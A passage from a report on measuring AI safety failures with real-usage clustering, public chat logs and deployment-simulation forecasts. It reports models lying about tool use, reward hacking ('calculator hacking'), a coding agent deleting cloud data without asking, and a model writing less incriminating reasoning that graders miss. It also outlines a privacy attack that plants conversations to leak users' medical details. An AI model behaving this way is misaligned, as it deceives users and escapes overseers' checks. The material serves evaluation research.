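Coverage is 88%, since 12% of the traffic falls in clusters with no test item. Counting clusters instead of traffic would give 60%, because the test set has items in three of the five clusters. The traffic figure better indicates how much of the overall failure rate the test could miss.

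Researchers who test search engines have found large gaps with similar checks. *Coverage, Not Averages* (2026) clustered the documents in NFCorpus, a medical search benchmark, and found that its queries touched only 51% of the clusters. Most of the untouched clusters were about methods, such as statistics and the design of clinical trials, and they held more than 1,700 documents. A new query set of about the same size, written with the clusters in mind, touched 90%. Queries on the neglected topics also exposed systematic failures that the original benchmark had missed.

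One item is enough to count a cluster as covered, but not to measure its failure rate. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) therefore defines coverage with an adjustable minimum number of items per group. In NFCorpus, only 11% of the documents were in clusters with at least five queries. Even five is very few for a safety test. If a model fails on 1% of requests in a cluster, five items will show no failure 95% of the time. A tester needs about 300 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

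A developer can't add 300 items to thousands of clusters, so they have to choose which gaps to fill first. *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems* (2025) ranks gaps by cluster size and how poorly the test covers the cluster. For safety work, it makes sense to consider the likely failure rate and the harm as well. In the table, medication questions might then rank above legal documents, even though they are a third as common.

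The developer can fill a gap by sampling real conversations from the cluster, which keeps the users' own phrasing, or by writing new items from the cluster's description, which doesn't expose anyone's conversation. Anthropic staff quoted on Simon Willison's blog used the second method when they wanted Claude to refuse fewer harmless requests. They looked at the topics Clio had found, then hired people to write data on those topics and generated more with models. According to third-party notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, on a page also titled *Clio*, real usage clusters informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of which tasks the model prefers. Items written from a cluster's description can match the topics of real use but may lack the messiness of real messages.

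### Estimating the uses nobody has seen

The coverage figure takes into account only the uses that turned up in the traffic sample, and some uses are too rare to have turned up at all. The Good-Turing estimate, which Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, traces back to code-breaking in the Second World War, gives their share of the traffic:

unseen share ≈ number of uses seen exactly once ÷ number of conversations in the sample

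If 120 uses appear exactly once in a sample of 10,000 conversations, about 1.2% of traffic belongs to uses the sample doesn't contain. This is because 120 of the conversations, or 1.2%, each have a use that appears in none of the other 9,999, and the next conversation to arrive should have a new use about as often.

The estimate is fairly rough at this sample size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case risk, or average squared error, between 0.608/n and 0.617/n for a sample of size n. With 10,000 conversations, the typical error is up to 0.8 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be 0.5% or 2%. With a million, it is at most about 0.08 points.

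The Chao1 estimator, used in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), estimates the number of unseen uses from how many uses occur once and how many occur twice. It divides the square of the first count by twice the second. If 60 uses appeared twice in our example, the estimate is 120² ÷ (2 × 60), or about 120 unseen uses, each making up roughly one conversation in 10,000.

An unseen share of 1.2% is large compared with the failure rates that safety tests are meant to measure. If the model failed in 5% of the unseen conversations, they would add 60 failures per 100,000 conversations overall, twice the total for model A in the e-mail example.

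The count also depends on what the tester treats as the same use, and k-means gives no usable definition. It assigns every conversation to one of k clusters, so it puts the first request to find loopholes in a will in the nearest cluster, perhaps the one for contracts, and the request isn't counted as new. If an analyst chooses k to get about a hundred conversations per cluster, few clusters will have a single member, whatever the traffic is like, and a minimum-size rule then deletes those few.

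The tester can avoid this by drawing up a taxonomy of uses before counting and adding a new entry for each conversation that fits none of them. Alternatively, the tester can set a distance cutoff and count the conversations whose embeddings have no neighbour within it. The second method extends the definition in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which writes the Good-Turing estimate as the share of items in a sample that match no other item.

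A very strict cutoff makes every conversation unique and the estimate 100%, while a very loose one brings the estimate to zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* notes that a method which keeps paraphrases apart inflates the count of single occurrences, so its estimates are upper bounds. The safest approach is to choose the cutoff by having people judge pairs of conversations, and to report the estimate at a few nearby cutoffs as well.

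Repeat users distort the estimate in the other direction. If one person asks the same unusual question five times in a week, that use no longer counts as a single occurrence, even though nobody else has asked it. Taking one conversation per user solves this, but the estimate then averages over users instead of conversations. Either way, the estimate covers only the old model's eligible traffic.

### Oversampling rare uses and weighting back

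Once the clusters have known shares, a developer can use them for stratified sampling. Suppose rare uses are 1% of traffic. A random sample of 10,000 items would contain only about 100 of them, so the developer draws 5,000 items from rare uses and 5,000 from common ones. Each item then needs a weight:

weight = cluster's share of traffic ÷ cluster's share of the test set

| | Rare uses | Common uses | Together |
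|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Test items | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| Failure rate, unweighted | 1% | 0.02% | 0.51% |
| Weight per item | 0.02 | 1.98 | |
| Failures after weighting | 1 | 1.98 | 2.98 |

The weighted failure rate is 2.98 in 10,000, or about 0.03%. The raw rate of 0.51% is 17 times too high because half the test set comes from uses that make up 1% of the traffic.

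Unequal weights make the overall estimate less precise. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 10,000² ÷ (5,000 × 0.02² + 5,000 × 1.98²), or about 5,100. If failures were equally common in both groups, the 10,000 items would estimate the overall failure rate only about as precisely as 5,100 random ones.

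The formula ignores where the failures fall, which matters a lot in this example because the single failure among common uses supplies two thirds of the weighted rate. Without that failure, the estimate would be 10 per 100,000 instead of 30, and with one more it would be 50. The 50 failures among rare uses give a solid estimate for those uses, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about the other 99% of traffic.

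A developer who only wants the overall rate should oversample much less. The error is smallest when each group's number of items is proportional to its traffic share times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's failure rate. With the rates in the table, rare uses would get about 660 of the 10,000 items. A developer who wants to compare two models on rare uses might still prefer 5,000, since 660 items would produce only six or seven failures. The true rates aren't known in advance, but a small pilot test can supply rough ones.

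Errors in the traffic shares cause errors in the weighted rate. If rare uses were really 2% of traffic, the weighted rate would be about 40 per 100,000 instead of 30. Clustering errors therefore matter even when the test set has no gaps.

### What topic clusters leave out

Clio mostly clusters conversations by topic, which is an imperfect guide to risk. A nurse checking the maximum dose of a painkiller and a person planning an overdose may ask nearly the same question, so their summaries would be nearly the same and the cluster's failure rate would combine both kinds of request. Risk can also depend on the task rather than the subject. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often failed to flag sexually explicit content when the user had asked for a translation of it.

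Clio can cluster conversations by features other than the request. Tamkin and colleagues note that the summary prompt determines which conversations end up close together, and suggest the user's prompting style as one alternative. A developer can also split topic clusters by language, length or the 1-to-5 concern score, which agreed well with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.84 on 200 conversations). But a thousand topics in 15 languages and three length bands make 45,000 groups, so a 10,000-item test set would leave most of them empty. It seems better to split only the clusters where failures would do the most harm.

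*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) instead looks for gaps using a model's internal activity. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into recognisable concepts, to measure how much ten benchmarks exercise each concept in Llama 3.1 8B. Most concepts got little coverage. Discussion of English Premier League football was among the best covered, and references to the user's own messages were among the worst. Clusters based on what users request would probably miss this gap, because people can refer back to their earlier messages in a conversation on any topic.

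Matching topics also doesn't help a test set capture behaviour that develops over a conversation. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gives the example of WildBench, a benchmark built from more than a million real chat logs, which includes histories of up to five turns but scores only a single response. A benchmark like this could cover every topic cluster and still not detect that a model gives in after a user pleads for ten turns.

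Coverage also depends heavily on the number of clusters, k. For the same traffic, the same 500-item test set might touch all of 50 clusters but can't touch more than 10% of 5,000 equally large ones. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as a continuous spread with no clear gaps between groups, so no value of k is correct. Changing the embedding model would also move the cluster boundaries. Two coverage figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same cluster centres, and a conclusion is more believable if it holds with a second embedding model and several values of k. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's clustering exactly, because the company keeps its values of k secret so that people running networks of fake accounts can't work out how much activity would escape notice.

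The minimum-size rule is the biggest problem for safety testing because it hides the rare uses testers most want to find. If a cluster needs at least 50 conversations, a use that makes up less than 0.5% of traffic can't form its own cluster in a sample of 10,000. A sample of a million lowers that limit to 0.005%, but a use shared by only a handful of people may still fail the separate test on accounts. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

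For its own safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the size rule and the privacy check on descriptions, and lets only a few authorised staff see the results. A developer building a test set could do the same. If its privacy policy doesn't allow this, it can pool conversations from all the dropped clusters into one leftover group, record the group's share of traffic, and sample test items from it automatically. The weights would then still cover all the traffic, though nobody would learn what the individual uses were.

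### Attacks on cluster summaries, and private clustering

The size rule and the instructions to omit names make leaks unlikely, but they don't guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a deliberate attempt to cause a leak. The attacker knows a few facts about a person and plants conversations meant to fall into the same cluster as that person's and trick the summarising model into repeating private details. The test used a local copy of Clio, with invented medical chats mixed with real chats from WildChat. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker could extract their medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no false answers. The model that checks the finished descriptions missed major leaks.

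The size of the threat to the live system is disputed. When Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and described defences it was exploring, but also commented on how feasible such an attack would be. In the audit that accompanied its 2026 pilot, outside testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit left out attackers who plant conversations, and that publishing cluster descriptions gives such attackers a reason to try. They concede that an attacker might need to insert millions of conversations, and fewer chats were vulnerable when the dataset was larger. The attacker must also be able to read the cluster descriptions, so a developer that shares them only within a small team is much less exposed than one that publishes them.

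Differential privacy gives published results a guarantee that doesn't rely on a model following instructions. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system from Google, applies it to the whole process. A private version of k-means produces the cluster centres. The system adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that look too small. For each sampled conversation, a model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the cluster's description from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversation.

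Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million chatbot conversations. They compared it with a simplified, non-private copy of Clio and measured how many of that copy's topics Urania recovered. A smaller privacy budget means stronger protection.

| Privacy budget for clustering and for keywords | Share of topics recovered |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 91% |
| 10 and 5 | 72% |
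| 8 and 4 | 46% |
| 4 and 2 | 27% |
| 2 and 1 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strongest. The first tightening, from 10 and 5 to 8 and 4, removed only 11% of the clusters but 36% of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically loses certain kinds of conversation, though they could not tell which. When a model compared individual private descriptions with non-private ones, it preferred the private ones 62% to 70% of the time. But the same kind of judge gave both sets less than 1.4 out of 5 on average for how well they summarised the conversations, so the preference is weak evidence that the private descriptions are good.

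Even the strongest setting gives a fairly loose guarantee. Its total privacy budget, including the noise added to cluster sizes, is at least 4. In the worst case, that could raise someone's confidence that a particular conversation was in the data from 50% to 98%. The guarantee also covers single conversations rather than each user's whole history.

Google has since applied Urania to conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana model to make or edit images (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?*, 2026). The study adds fixed multiple-choice questions about each conversation and publishes the answers under differential privacy as well. Fixed questions avoid the hardest step, which is discovering the categories privately, but they can only count uses that somebody thought to ask about.

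Measuring coverage with private clusters can hide gaps in a test set. A test set that covers all 300 clusters left at the strongest privacy setting would appear complete, even if it contained nothing from most of the topics that the privacy noise had removed.

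## Replaying real conversations with a model not yet released

A developer with a sample of real conversations can replay them with the candidate model and count the failures. OpenAI calls its version of this method deployment simulation, and has published forecasts made with it along with how far off they were.

Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll described an early form of this method, called production evaluations, on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025. OpenAI then included experimental estimates of this kind in its system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5. In a fuller paper in June 2026, Williams and colleagues refined the December post's misbehaviour categories and compared forecasts for several releases with what happened afterwards.

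### From prefix to forecast

Suppose a user spends six turns drafting a complaint to her landlord and then writes "ok, send it". The old model replied that it couldn't send e-mail. The candidate might say the same, or it might claim to have sent the letter. Replaying thousands of such moments gives a rate for each kind of failure. Williams and colleagues work in this order:

1. Draw user turns uniformly from recent traffic with the old model, and keep each conversation up to and including that turn.
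2. Give each prefix to the candidate, in an environment as close to the real product as possible, and record its next response.
3. Have an automated auditor search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any important discoveries to the list of tracked categories, write a grader prompt for each category, and then stop changing the prompts.
5. Count how often each grader flags a response. That rate is the forecast.
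6. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

A grader looks for one predefined behaviour, while the auditor looks for anything odd. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a way to find unknown failures in live traffic from how users react to them. An auditor working before release doesn't have these reactions, because a replay stops before the user can respond.

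The notation 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. The failure rate in those responses is the forecast for GPT-5.4, and it is checked against the failure rate in GPT-5.4's own traffic.

### The test on four releases

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. It tracked 20 categories, eleven of which were disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm. The other nine mostly concerned deceptive or evasive behaviour, such as inventing tool results or claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final response in each conversation.

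The team forecast rates for each of the three later models, which gave 60 pairs of forecast and realised rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but the team fixed its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results.

Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones. The no-change baseline assumes that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one did. The hard-prompt baseline uses Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's hard test set. Scores on hard prompts aren't failure rates in ordinary use, so for each category the team fitted a straight line, on log scales, relating the three earlier models' test scores to their production rates, and used it to estimate a rate for GPT-5.4. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and this baseline covers only nine of the disallowed-content categories.

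### Whether failures became more or less common

In 13 cases, a disallowed-content rate changed by at least 1.5× from one release to the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts in 7. The team predicted the direction by comparing the old model's simulated rate with the new model's, so a flaw in the simulation that affects both models equally cancels out.

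Replay predicted better than the hard prompts, but its lead is smaller than it looks. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model scored 0% unsafe, so the test predicted no change and was counted wrong each time. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. Across all 27 changes, including the small ones, replay was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

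The 13 cases also pool three releases. Only four came from GPT-5.4, the one release with forecasts made blind. Replay got all four right, while the hard prompts got two right. Replay's only miss in the 13 was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 turns while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. Across all tracked categories with large changes, including those the hard prompts don't cover, replay was right 84% of the time.

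### How close the forecast rates came

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× across all forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale.

That correlation is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because some failures are always far more common than others. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the rate for fabricated facts was about 320 per 100,000 turns and for extremism about 5. Any forecast that gets this ordering roughly right, including one that reuses the last release's rates, will correlate well with the real rates. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the real rates is about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is about 1.5× for both.

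The individual categories show where replay helped and where it did harm. All rates here are per 100,000 turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Forecast error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
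| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The strongest evidence for replay comes from lying about tools. The rate tripled between releases, and replay forecast the new rate almost exactly, while a developer relying on the old rate would have had no warning of the increase. But for fabricated facts, replay predicted that the rate would halve, and it rose instead.

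For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count. If a category has K failures in N sampled turns and the forecast was p, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] ÷ N

and lower is better. A forecast of exactly zero would score infinitely badly if even one failure turned up, so the team turned counts into rates with the formula (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1). By this rule, a simulation of 200,000 turns with no failures gives a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000.

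On this score, replay did not beat the no-change baseline. It did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to replay about two-thirds of the time.

The average depends heavily on a few common failures. The 2.5× error on fabricated facts worsened replay's average, relative to the baseline's, more than the 21× error on calculator hacking did. Replay would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, and would have lost by more if lying about tools were excluded. With only 20 categories, the test can't rule out that replay is somewhat better or somewhat worse than assuming no change.

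Williams and colleagues report that replay beat the no-change baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the other 9. They attribute this to GPT-5.4 resembling GPT-5.2 in many categories, and to a fixed bias in the simulation that matters most when little else changes. This explanation is reasonable, but the split favours replay because the first group includes only categories where the no-change baseline is off by at least 1.5×. A developer doesn't know before release which categories those will be. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 12 of 13 result as a 92% success rate and did not mention the failure to beat the no-change baseline.

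It seems sensible for a developer with last release's figures to use the old rate as the default estimate and the replay to detect large changes, because the old rate can't reveal a change or a behaviour that the old model never showed.

### The preregistration and its amendments

The team preregistered the GPT-5.4 test by publicly filing its forecasts, scoring rule and statistical tests in advance. This prevents researchers from adjusting a forecast or choosing a flattering test once they know the results. The measurement window ran from 7 to 21 days after the model's release.

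The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It later made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, weeks after the measurement window had closed. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, and the amendment changed only the forecasts. By that account, the second forecasts were blind to the outcomes, though made after the release. Outsiders have to take the team's word for this, and people who had been using GPT-5.4 for weeks may have had some idea of how it behaved.

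After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its inputs. An error in the code had made the hard-prompt baseline too weak. Someone had also copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change baseline look much worse than it was. Correcting the mistakes hurt the team's own method both times. Williams and colleagues give the results at each stage:

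| Version of the analysis | Wins against no change | p | Wins against hard prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. The test takes the difference between the two methods' scores in each category, tries every combination of plus and minus signs on those differences, and counts how many combinations favour replay at least as strongly as the observed one. Nine categories give 512 combinations, and 24 of them met that criterion in the final analysis, giving a p-value of 0.047.

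That result just passes the usual 5% threshold, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts filed before release did not pass the threshold against either baseline. So there is suggestive evidence that replay forecasts rates better than hard prompts do, but no good evidence yet that it does better than assuming no change.

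Hard prompts can be expected to forecast rates badly, though, because once a model passes every prompt in a hard set, the set can't show how often the model still fails elsewhere. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 turns. The real rate was 11.4, and replay had forecast 12.0.

### Calculator hacking and the two sources of error

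Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that earns credit in training without doing what its developers wanted.

This behaviour was the only significant new kind of misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. When they ran the automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, it found the behaviour. They made this check in retrospect, on one fairly common failure, and describe it as limited evidence that the audit would catch others. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real traffic found no new kinds of misbehaviour above the study's detection threshold.

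Yet calculator hacking also had the worst forecast in the GPT-5.4 test. The forecast from replay was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, close to zero, but the actual rate was 35.2, about three times the rate in GPT-5.2.

To explain such errors, the team ran one more simulation after the release, with GPT-5.4 answering prefixes from its own traffic, or 5.4 → 5.4. This splits the error in two:

- The environment error is the gap between 5.4 → 5.4 and GPT-5.4's real traffic. The model and the source of the conversations are the same, so apart from sampling noise the gap comes from differences between the simulation and the real product.
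- The prefix error is the gap between 5.4 → 5.2 and 5.4 → 5.4. The model and the simulation are the same, so the gap comes from using the old model's conversations.

The two parts multiply:

forecast ÷ real rate = (5.4 → 5.2 ÷ 5.4 → 5.4) × (5.4 → 5.4 ÷ real rate)

The two errors can therefore partly cancel. If the simulation produces half as many failures as the real product, but the old prefixes cause 1.5 times as many as the new ones, the forecast is 0.75 of the real rate. The total error is then 1.33×, smaller than either the 2× error from the simulation or the 1.5× error from the prefixes, so a forecast may be accurate despite both errors.

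For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5×. Since the prefix error was at most 2.5×, the environment error for calculator hacking was at least 8×. They suspect the main cause was that they generated responses through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. Differences in tools are harder to fix, because a web search during a replay may not return what it would have returned to the user. Calculator hacking depends on the browser tool, so a small difference in that tool's set-up could plausibly suppress it.

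The team had expected changes in users' conversations to matter more. Environment errors are preferable for a developer because better engineering can reduce them, whereas nobody can sample the conversations people will have with a model before its release. Taking prefixes from the most recent traffic would probably reduce the prefix error too.

A developer can also measure the environment error before release by replaying the current model on its own traffic and comparing the result with the real rates. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 turns and its real rate was 56.0, so the simulation underestimated the rate by about a third even before GPT-5.4 was tested.

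Multiplying the old model's real rate by the simulated change is one way to correct for such a bias, but it helps only slightly on average. Across the nine disallowed-content categories with published figures, it reduces the average error from about 1.5× to 1.4× and makes several forecasts worse, evidently because the bias isn't the same for every model. The correction helps more for harassment, where it raises the forecast from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the real rate of 63.4.

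### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) contains forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, based on conversation prefixes from GPT-5.5's traffic. OpenAI expected Sol to produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. The notable exceptions were sexual content, which was forecast to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and bad responses on mental health, to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Among misaligned behaviours, OpenAI expected about 30% fewer false claims of completed work.

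OpenAI identified these changes with a statistical test that gives a false alarm up to 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many categories at once. Even if nothing had changed in 20 categories, the test could flag two on average, so some of the announced changes may be noise.

The card also reports the environment error, which OpenAI measured by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own traffic. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content, where most gaps were small enough to be chance, and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour, where several were too large to be chance. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the simulated GPT-5.6, but the earlier simulation badly underestimated this behaviour, so the result is reassuring only to the extent that repairs since then have fixed the problem.

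OpenAI did not carry out the final step of the method, checking the forecast after release, for GPT-5.5. It says it had changed the simulation too much to fairly compare the forecasts in the GPT-5.5 card with the real rates, and it promises to prioritize such checks. This problem will recur as long as a developer keeps improving its pipeline. One remedy is to save the old graders and sampling code and run them once more on the new model's traffic, even if a better version exists.

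OpenAI also uses replay to forecast how coding agents will behave inside the company, with a language model supplying the tool results. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. When OpenAI then monitored Sol's real internal use, it saw increases of similar size. This supports the method, although some of the prefixes came from conversations with a near-final version of Sol, which made the forecast easier. In September, OpenAI reported in the GPT-6 Astra card that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

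### What one reply leaves out

Deployment simulation tests a single response. If the prefix ends at the twentieth user message, the old model wrote all nineteen earlier replies. A candidate that flatters people a little more in each reply might have changed the conversation considerably by then, but the replay uses the conversation the user had with the old model. It also stops before the user answers the candidate, so it can't show whether the candidate would give in if she pleaded, or correct a false claim if she questioned it.

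Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. The prefix error includes any effect of the old model's replies, because prefixes from GPT-5.4's traffic contain GPT-5.4's own earlier replies and those from GPT-5.2's traffic do not. That error was at most about 2.5×, so for these models and categories, the old model's replies did not make the forecasts unusable.

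This may not hold for every failure. Emotional reliance, in which a model encourages an unhealthy dependence on itself, seems especially likely to build up over a long conversation, and replay underestimated it threefold. Testing only a single turn may explain the gap, though the environment may also have contributed. Still, a developer worried about gradual harms has reason to test whole conversations as well.

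The GPT-5 models in the study also resembled each other. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method will work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Old traffic contains few requests for things only the new model can do.

### Graders and readable reasoning

A forecast can match the rate measured after release even when the grader is wrong, because the same grader's errors affect both numbers. For example, if the grader misses half of all invented tool results and the true rate is 60 per 100,000 turns, the simulation might forecast 30 and the check after release might also find 30. To find the true rate, people have to label some of the responses themselves, including ones the grader passed.

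Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, but they accept that the graders may be imperfect. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that labels may be less precise for rare behaviours and that its grader for fabricated facts is known to raise many false alarms.

Several categories also require the grader to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The study defines a fabricated fact as a claim the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. Without the reasoning, a grader couldn't distinguish a lie from a mistake.

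This makes the measured rate depend on how openly a model reasons. If a new model lies as often as the old one but writes less about it in its reasoning, the grader will record an improvement. The check after release won't reveal the problem, because the same grader will miss such lies in real traffic too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. Some of the drop in flags on the internal coding tasks could therefore come from less revealing reasoning, although OpenAI also found Astra better behaved in other alignment tests.

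### Public logs for outside testers

The results so far all come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. Outsiders can run the same kind of replay on public conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion to the main paper, describes how well this works with WildChat.

WildChat collected its million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, through a page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. In the sample Sheahan and Carroll drew, about 67% of the conversations had no more than two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. People who know their chats will become public may avoid sensitive subjects.

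Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat estimates were surprisingly good given the age of the data, with an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from recent private logs. An outsider could use this method to tell a failure that occurs a few times in 100,000 turns from one that occurs a few hundred times.

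Comparing models is harder. Predictions based on WildChat replays correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An auditor shouldn't declare one model safer than another based on a small difference in one category.

Sheahan and Carroll ran a similar analysis on five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If a WildChat estimate is 10 per 100,000 turns, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. The correlation between predicted and real rates on a log scale was 0.65. The replays still reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the WildChat conversations, which were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, predate that behaviour by more than a year.

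Predictions were weakest for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to tool use, including lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. They report raw errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. This is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6× for misaligned behaviour as a whole, so a few extreme cases may account for much of the 37-fold difference. Either way, short chats from 2023 contain little of the tool use that these failures depend on.

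Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. To imitate their position, Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader and repeated the WildChat test on the misalignment categories. The average error rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.115). But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error in one category, concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a certainty, grew about threefold when the grader couldn't read the reasoning.

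Sheahan and Carroll generated the WildChat responses with the same safety systems that ChatGPT uses. An outside researcher who reaches a model through its API may get a different system prompt and different filters. This would add an environment error that these tests don't include and that only the developer could measure.

Public prefixes also allow comparisons between different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prefixes to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each response contained any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that writes artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Of the 55 possible pairs of these eleven models, 53 were ranked in the same order by both methods.

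It isn't clear what this agreement means. A model's behaviour in ordinary chats may reveal something about how it behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more cautious reading, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults such as making things up. The rankings could also be similar because newer models do better on both tests. The judge may be biased towards OpenAI's models as well. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is another OpenAI model and could have the same bias. Nobody has compared these results with other developers' real traffic, so the error figures for WildChat apply only to OpenAI's models. WildChat may suit those models unusually well because its conversations came from earlier OpenAI models.

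Another public collection, such as LMSYS-Chat-1M, would need its own comparison with production traffic before anyone could give an error range for forecasts based on it. Only a developer can make that comparison, but it could publish the error figures without releasing any private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to do this for newer datasets that include long conversations and tool use.

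## Simulating users with language models

A replay ends before the user can answer the candidate model. The user's next message in the log often doesn't fit the candidate's response. For example, the old model may have asked for an order number, while the candidate asks for an e-mail address. To see what happens next, a developer needs new user replies, which usually come from a simulated user when there are thousands of conversations.

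Simulated users also help when logs are missing or scarce. A developer about to launch a flight-booking agent has no conversations with it to sample. Even when logs exist, some groups of users are very rare in them. If people over 80 send one message in 2,000, a sample of 10,000 contains about five of theirs. A simulator can generate as many of these missing conversations as the developer wants, but it is hard to check whether they are realistic with few or no real ones for comparison.

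### What a simulated user needs

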